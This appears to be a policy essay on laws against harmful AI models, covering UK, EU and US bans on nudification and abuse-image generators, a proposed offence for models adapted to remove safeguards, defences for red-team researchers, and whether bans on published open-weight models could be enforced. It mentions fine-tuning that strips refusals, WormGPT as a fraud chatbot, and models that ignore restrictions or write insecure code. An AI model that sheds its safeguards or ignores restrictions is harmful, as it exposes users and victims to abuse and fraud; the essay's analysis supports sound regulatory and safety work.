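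Deployers break the rules only if they use a system for the purpose of generating the forbidden material. A studio that draws landscapes with an image model that has no safeguards does not break them, and neither does someone who produces a forbidden image by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional reasons, so a teenager who uses one at home to undress a classmate in a photograph would fall under national criminal law instead.

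The European Commission's 2 December notice, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, says that national authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court. The Commission published draft guidelines the same day and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines would be a good place to say when a set of weights counts as a system.

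The three laws restrict different acts.

| Act | UK abuse-image offence (not yet in force) | UK intimate-image offence | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or modifying | Illegal for the forbidden purpose | Illegal if a reasonable person would see the forbidden purpose | Not restricted in itself |
| Publishing | Illegal, with a defence for suppliers who had no cause to suspect | Same test as for training, with a defence of all reasonable steps | Illegal on the market if the purpose is forbidden or the safeguards are inadequate |
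| Hosting | Legal until the host knows, then it must remove the file promptly | Same | Not addressed directly |
| Possessing | Illegal, with defences | Legal | Legal |
| Running | Older offences cover creating the images | A separate offence covers creating the images | Illegal for deployers who aim to create the material |

### What hosting sites have done

The British rules on hosting give a site like Hugging Face a reason to act on complaints, but less reason to look for generators itself, because it commits no offence until it knows about one. Looking would also be difficult, because an employee who runs a suspicious model to check it creates an illegal image if the suspicion is correct. Without permission to test, the site has to rely on file names, descriptions, sample pictures and reports from users.

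One of the largest removals happened before any of these laws applied. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, mainly because payment companies pressured it. Users then uploaded thousands of the removed models to Hugging Face.

In its first enquiries, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps, but its notice names no site that hosts model weights. The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites.

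### American laws

No federal law appears to ban a model because of its purpose. Congress has concentrated on images instead. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

Some states go further. Since January 2026, Texas has forbidden people to develop or distribute an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. This test is much weaker than the British ones, because the maker of a model trained on abuse images could argue that it was also meant to draw cartoons, and a prosecutor would have to prove that it wasn't. Minnesota bans nudification technology, and xAI has challenged that law in court. In California, a company that knowingly keeps providing services to a deepfake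 pornography site can be liable, which is closer to the British hosting rule.

American copyright law offers a better definition than "sole intent". Its ban on tools for unlocking DVDs, which the film studios used against Eric Corley, covers any tool that is primarily designed to defeat copy protection, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A court can therefore look beyond the maker's stated intentions. Copying the British possession offence in the United States would be harder, because the First Amendment protects some images of fictional children and, to a degree, what people keep at home.

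### Would "adapted to remove safeguards" work?

None of these laws covers a chatbot that answers every question. A legislature could try to fill that gap by borrowing the wording of section 72 to criminalise making, possessing or supplying a model adapted to remove safeguards. Three cases show how that would work.

In the first case, a man downloads an image model that has no safeguards and trains it on abuse images. The new offence doesn't cover him because there were no safeguards for him to remove, but Section 72 easily would. The definition therefore works worst for the most harmful of the three models.

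In the second case, a developer retrains a general chat model so that it stops refusing, as Hartford did with WizardLM. The existing laws don't apply, because the developer didn't make the model to generate sexual images. The new offence would apply in full, as it would to Perplexity's retrained R1 and to a security team that wants a model to stop refusing to analyse an attack. It would not apply to people who publish base models.

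This result follows because the two kinds of purpose differ. An abuse-image generator has almost no lawful use outside police work and testing, so proving its purpose comes close to proving that its maker did wrong. Removing refusals, however, is only a method, which both novelists and fraudsters can use. The defence for people who didn't know what they had would also be useless, since people download uncensored models precisely because they don't refuse.

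A legislator could limit the offence to a specific harm, for example by covering only models adapted to remove safeguards against helping with biological weapons. However, the usual methods of removing safeguards suppress every kind of refusal at once, so a model that somebody uncensored to write erotica has probably lost its safeguards on weapons too.

The offence could instead require proof that the person wanted to help criminals. England already has a similar law. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an article, including a program or data, while knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud or intending it to be used that way. In 2023 criminals advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails that was reportedly built on an open-weight model. Selling it in England would very probably have been illegal without any new law about AI. A requirement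 like this would not criminalise what Hartford did, but it would do little about an anonymous upload with no description, which gives a prosecutor almost no evidence of intent.

The remaining option is to add an ability requirement, so that the offence covers only modified copies that can do serious damage. This version would be the most useful against hacking and biological weapons, but a model's purpose would then matter much less than its danger. It would overlap with testing modified copies before release, but would still be useful for models published abroad and models that prove more dangerous than the tests suggested.

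### Defences for researchers

The third case is a safety researcher who removes a model's safeguards to see what an attacker could do with it. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss, and Hossain and colleagues did it to 21 models. Both acted deliberately and knew what they were making, so they would be guilty of the new offence unless it included a defence.

Section 72 has defences for the intelligence services, for the regulator Ofcom, and for anyone who acts to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A university researcher could try to rely on the last of these, but would have to prove it in court after being charged. The government also wanted to let approved organisations test models, but at first planned to allow this only for abuse-image generators. In November 2025 it proposed a wider defence. According to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025),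 this also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It protects only people whom the government has authorised.

The EU's ban on child abuse material, by contrast, allows for testers whom national law recognises as acting lawfully, so the protection may vary between countries. The recitals give the example of "red-teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. For fake nudes of adults, a tester can avoid the legal problem by using photographs of people who have agreed to this use.

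Requiring permission to test models is reasonable for abuse images, because the tests themselves produce criminal material, some of it showing real victims, and few organisations need to run them. It would be a bad rule for language models, because researchers would need official approval to check whether a few hours of retraining removes a company's safeguards. It usually does, and some of the people who discovered this might never have applied for approval.

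A law on uncensored language models could avoid most of this by restricting only the publication of modified weights, not modification or possession. OpenAI reported its results without releasing its three modified models, and other researchers could usually do the same. Outsiders couldn't check the exact models behind a published result, but they could repeat the experiment on their own copies.

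## Could a ban on a published model be enforced?

A government may conclude that a model is too dangerous only after people have downloaded it, because a test missed something or the developer published it from abroad. It could then forbid people to host the model, sell access to it, use it at work or keep a copy. Such a ban could probably remove the model from the main websites and large companies within weeks. It would do little to stop people who already had a copy from keeping it, particularly if the model ran on a home computer.

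### The futility argument

The usual objection is that a ban comes too late and stops the wrong people. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that once weights are published "they are shared globally in minutes". On this view, an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would still download the model. Popular files do spread quickly. In 2013, people downloaded the plans for the Liberator pistol about 100,000 times in two days.

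Only small models can be downloaded in minutes. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, a four-gigabyte model takes about five minutes, while a compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at roughly 1,500 gigabytes, would take about 33 hours. A government would need much longer than that to draft a ban, so the slower download rarely helps enforcement.

MacCarthy replies that governments outlaw many things, including copyright infringement and child abuse images, even though some people will break the law. People have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. MacCarthy wants to ban only models that have failed a safety review, and expects a ban to make them about as attractive to ordinary companies as stolen credit cards.

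Peng judges a ban by whether a determined criminal can still get the model, and MacCarthy by how many people will. If the harm grows with the number of users, as it does with fake nudes and routine fraud, a ban that halves that number is worth having. If one person with one copy could start a pandemic, a ban that leaves a few thousand copies in circulation offers much less protection.

### Which models need a server?

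Software that runs a model normally keeps all the weights in memory. The number of bytes needed is the number of parameters times the bits stored for each one, divided by eight. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Users can round them to 4 bits, which leaves only 16 possible values for each stored number and usually lowers the model's quality a little. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) puts a 70-billion-parameter model at about 70 gigabytes with 8 bits per parameter, so it would take about 35 gigabytes with 4 bits.

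| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Where the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | Slightly too big for a top gaming card with 32 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server |
| 3 trillion (about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1,500 GB | Several servers |

These figures leave out the working memory a model needs for each conversation. There is also no sharp boundary between servers and private machines. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory for about $10,000, and an enthusiast with two of them could run a trillion-parameter model, though slowly.

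Most downloaded models are far smaller than the most capable ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20 billion in 2025, but the median was only 406 million. Even a 20-billion-parameter model takes up only 10 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits per parameter. A ban enforced through servers would therefore miss most models in use, though it would cover the most capable ones.

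It would also cover less each year. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. If that rate held, a model as capable as a trillion-parameter one would need 50 gigabytes after one year, fit on the gaming card after about 14 months, and need 5 gigabytes after two years. This is a rough guide, because the models Puri analysed were much weaker than today's best and some developers train models to do well on particular tests.

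Other estimates support this. Epoch AI estimated that models that run on a single gaming card trail the frontier by a year or less, but warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer. In a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, Ahmad Osman forecast that a new model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one such card by late 2027. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, so Osman's forecast implies that single-card models trail closed ones by about two years.

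Anyone with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro can use its answers to train a small model, a process called distillation, without Moonshot noticing. A ban that named only the original would not cover the small model.

### Developers and hosting sites

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what form a ban on open-weight models would take. Such a ban would probably consist of separate rules for the organisations that handle a model on its way to a user.

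Once a model's weights are published, the developer is the least effective target for enforcement. Congress could let a court order an American developer to remove its download page, and sanctions could penalise a foreign developer, but neither would retrieve copies already downloaded. Stopping the developer from publishing updates might do harm, because people who kept the model would never get a corrected version.

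The government could instead allow the developer to supply the model only to approved users. It would first have to amend the export rules, which don't cover weights that are already public. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* objects that developers would have to check every downloader's identity, which would end open access, and that foreigners could still get the files by theft or through intermediaries. Meta released the first LLaMA only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone leaked it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Export controls would also do little about misuse by Americans.

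Hosting sites are a better target because there are few of them and the largest is American. Congress could require a site to remove a listed model within 48 hours of a notice, the deadline the Take It Down Act sets for intimate images. This would intrude little on privacy, since the files are already public.

Finding every copy of a banned model would be hard. A site can check whether an upload's hash matches that of the banned file, but rounding the weights or fine-tuning them for a few minutes changes the hash. Comparing the weights themselves would catch many altered copies, but it would also flag harmless models derived from the same original. Legislators would have to decide whether the ban still covers a version retrained for another purpose, such as translating Welsh.

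Users who want the model could go to ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site in China, or to BitTorrent. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when Civitai's users moved thousands of removed models to Hugging Face. Most people who were only curious would probably not bother, especially if a legal model did nearly the same job.

### Cloud companies and business users

A ban would affect cloud companies differently depending on the service they offer. Some run a model themselves and sell its answers, so they know which model they are running and can withdraw it in an afternoon. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but directs policymakers towards companies that provide access to models.

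Cloud companies also rent out bare machines, and normally don't look at what customers run on them. Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit on three servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. At $3 per chip per hour, renting the servers would cost $72 an hour, which a criminal gang could easily afford. To stop the gang from running the model, the cloud company would have to inspect its customers' software or memory.

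SemiAnalysis complained that the AI Diffusion Rule would have made confidential computing effectively illegal, because cloud companies would have had to track what customers did with clusters of more than about 10,000 chips. A ban on running one model would require the same scrutiny of customers with clusters about 400 times smaller, including hospitals and law firms that rent servers to keep their data private. Congress could reasonably settle for requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and keep records that police can obtain with a warrant. That would help investigators after an attack, but it would not stop someone who used a stolen identity or a foreign provider.

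Businesses are the easiest users to reach. The Commerce Department could use its supply-chain powers, as it did against Kaspersky's antivirus software, and most companies would obey because they have auditors, insurers and something to lose. A company might still break the rule by accident if it bought a product built on a renamed copy of the banned model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that a true ban on downloads may be unlawful, which would explain why the restrictions Congress has enacted all work through government purchasing.

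The argument that a ban would be futile assumes that law-abiding users do no harm. That is mostly true of misuse but not of misalignment, because a model that ignores restrictions or writes insecure code does damage inside the networks of companies that use it with no harmful intent. A ban on business use would prevent much of that damage, even if every criminal ignored it.

The more models a ban covers, the more it would cost companies. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, a group of startups, called a ban on open models "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). That could be true of a ban on every open model, or every Chinese one. Removing one model that failed a safety test would cost much less, because most companies could switch to another, as DoorDash expected to do. The think tank Brookings says that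 banning Chinese models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares such a ban to America's tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices for buyers. This objection is also weaker against a safety test that American models can fail.

### Chips

Chip controls can't withdraw a published model, but they can limit how many people run the largest models and how soon a Chinese developer can train the next one. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security's opinions on remote access covered computing power as well as software.

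A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to export advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, in other countries under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. Data centres that already provided this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a licence or may face export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it excludes many American-owned buyers.

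"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them in one data centre or a group of linked data centres. If each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 760 chips could repeat the training of R1's underlying model in about four months. They would need more than a year to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and over ten years to reach 10^26. But they could run about 30 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at once, so the rule seriously hinders training a frontier model but is only a minor obstacle to using one.

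Chinese companies could rent chips in several unlinked data centres, staying under the limit in each. This would work better for running models than for training them, since chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly. American policy also has a gap, because in January BIS moved applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026).

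The November rule burdens companies with no interest in language models. SemiAnalysis pointed out that the Diffusion Rule would have treated Volvo as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it, and a company's ultimate parent also matters under the November rule. The November rule does not restrict publishing, and it formally deleted 4E091, the Diffusion Rule's category for closed weights.

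Supporters and critics of chip controls disagree less about what the controls do than about how useful that is. FDD (2025), a think tank that favours controls, says they raise China's costs and delay its progress. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese computing resources, but argues that developers like DeepSeek adapt by making their models more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) supports the point about efficiency, finding that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Just Security concludes that controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when open releases spread progress around the world. Even a few months can be valuable if defenders use them to fix software, so delay is a reasonable aim for a chip rule, although such a rule is not a ban.

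### Private computers

A legislature could make it a crime to possess a listed model, as Britain plans to do with AI models made to generate child sexual abuse images. In the United States, the First Amendment might block such a law if weights are speech. Enforcement would be difficult anywhere. A laptop can run an eight-billion-parameter model offline, and from outside the house it looks the same as a laptop running a video game. To find the model, police would need a reason to search that computer, or the state would have to make every computer scan its own files.

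Limits on home computing power wouldn't work either. Puri estimated how much computing power an attacker would need for disinformation, sexual extortion, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns, assuming that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough. Ten old data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, provided more than even the highest estimate. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation system needed more computing power than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop that work.

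A possession offence would mainly be useful after an arrest. If police seized a fraudster's computer and found a banned model on it, prosecutors could add a charge that is easier to prove than the fraud. But the same law would cover a researcher who forgot to delete an old download.

### What other bans achieved

Past efforts to stop file sharing offer some evidence on whether a ban could be enforced. In April 2009 Sweden made it easier for copyright owners to identify people who shared files. The economists Adermon and Liang found that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% over the next six months. Both effects then almost disappeared, probably because enforcement was weak.

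Danaher and colleagues found that when British internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly switched to other pirate sites. Blocking 53 sites in 2014 reduced piracy and raised the use of legal subscription services by 7 to 12%. A ban on a model would likewise have to cover many sites at once, and would work better if people had a good legal alternative. But a health ministry worried about engineered viruses would care most about the few people who kept trying to get the model, so a partial reduction would help it less than it helps a record company.

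The law on DVD decryption was much better at stopping products than code. The order against Corley removed DeCSS from one website, while copies stayed on many others. American courts later stopped 321 Studios and RealNetworks from selling programs that copied DVDs, so DVD copying never became a standard feature of commercial software, but people could still find free programs that did it. A ban on a small model would probably have a similar result.

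The campaign against child abuse images has had more support from governments than any ban on software. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, the share of known material hosted in Britain fell from 18% in 1996 to under 1% by 2003 and has stayed there. But much of the hosting moved to other countries, and the trade continued. Nearly all governments agree that these images should be illegal, while they have no such agreement about any language model.

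MacCarthy also claims that gun bans have greatly improved public safety, but the evidence is mixed. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia banned many semi-automatic weapons and bought back about 650,000 guns. Chapman and colleagues (2016) found that there were no mass shootings over the next two decades and that gun deaths fell faster than before. But suicides and homicides without guns fell too, so they couldn't tell how much the law had contributed. Guns are also a poor comparison for model weights, because someone who hands over a model can keep a copy.

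### Could the United States and China agree?

Most of what escapes these controls goes abroad, so MacCarthy regards jurisdiction as the real enforcement problem. He recommends cooperation with China, starting with the talks on AI safety that were due to begin in September 2026. The two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres, and MacCarthy thinks they could also cooperate on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, provided the agreement stays narrow and technical.

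China has its own reasons to want such a ban. A pathogen released elsewhere could spread to China, and criminals can use Kimi K3.1 Pro to attack a Chinese bank as easily as an American one. China's draft export catalogue suggests that the government is already considering limits on what Chinese developers send abroad. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States cannot regulate AI at home because China won't.

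Beijing also has strong reasons to refuse an agreement that would stop Chinese developers from publishing their best models. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, China offers open models to developing countries as a way for them to control their own digital infrastructure. Sharma argues that free weights also draw these countries towards Chinese chips and cloud services. The agreement would weaken that strategy, and Chinese officials might suspect that this was its purpose.

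MacCarthy proposes increasing American leverage by making safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States. This would give Washington something to offer, but less than it would have with cars, because developers would lose little immediate revenue if they lost users like Airbnb and DoorDash, which pay them nothing. Moonshot has more at stake, because it sells access to its models and its licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

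An agreement could begin with a common test for hacking and biological dangers, run on a modified copy of each model before publication. Each government could then make its hosting sites remove any model that failed, so that a file banned from Hugging Face did not stay on ModelScope. Publication is visible to everyone, so compliance would be easier to check than with a limit on training, which a laboratory can do in secret. A violation would be discovered too late to stop that model from spreading, but the other government could respond before the next one was published.

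France would also have to join the ban, since Mistral publishes trillion-parameter models from Paris. More countries would have to join as smaller models improve and training gets cheaper.
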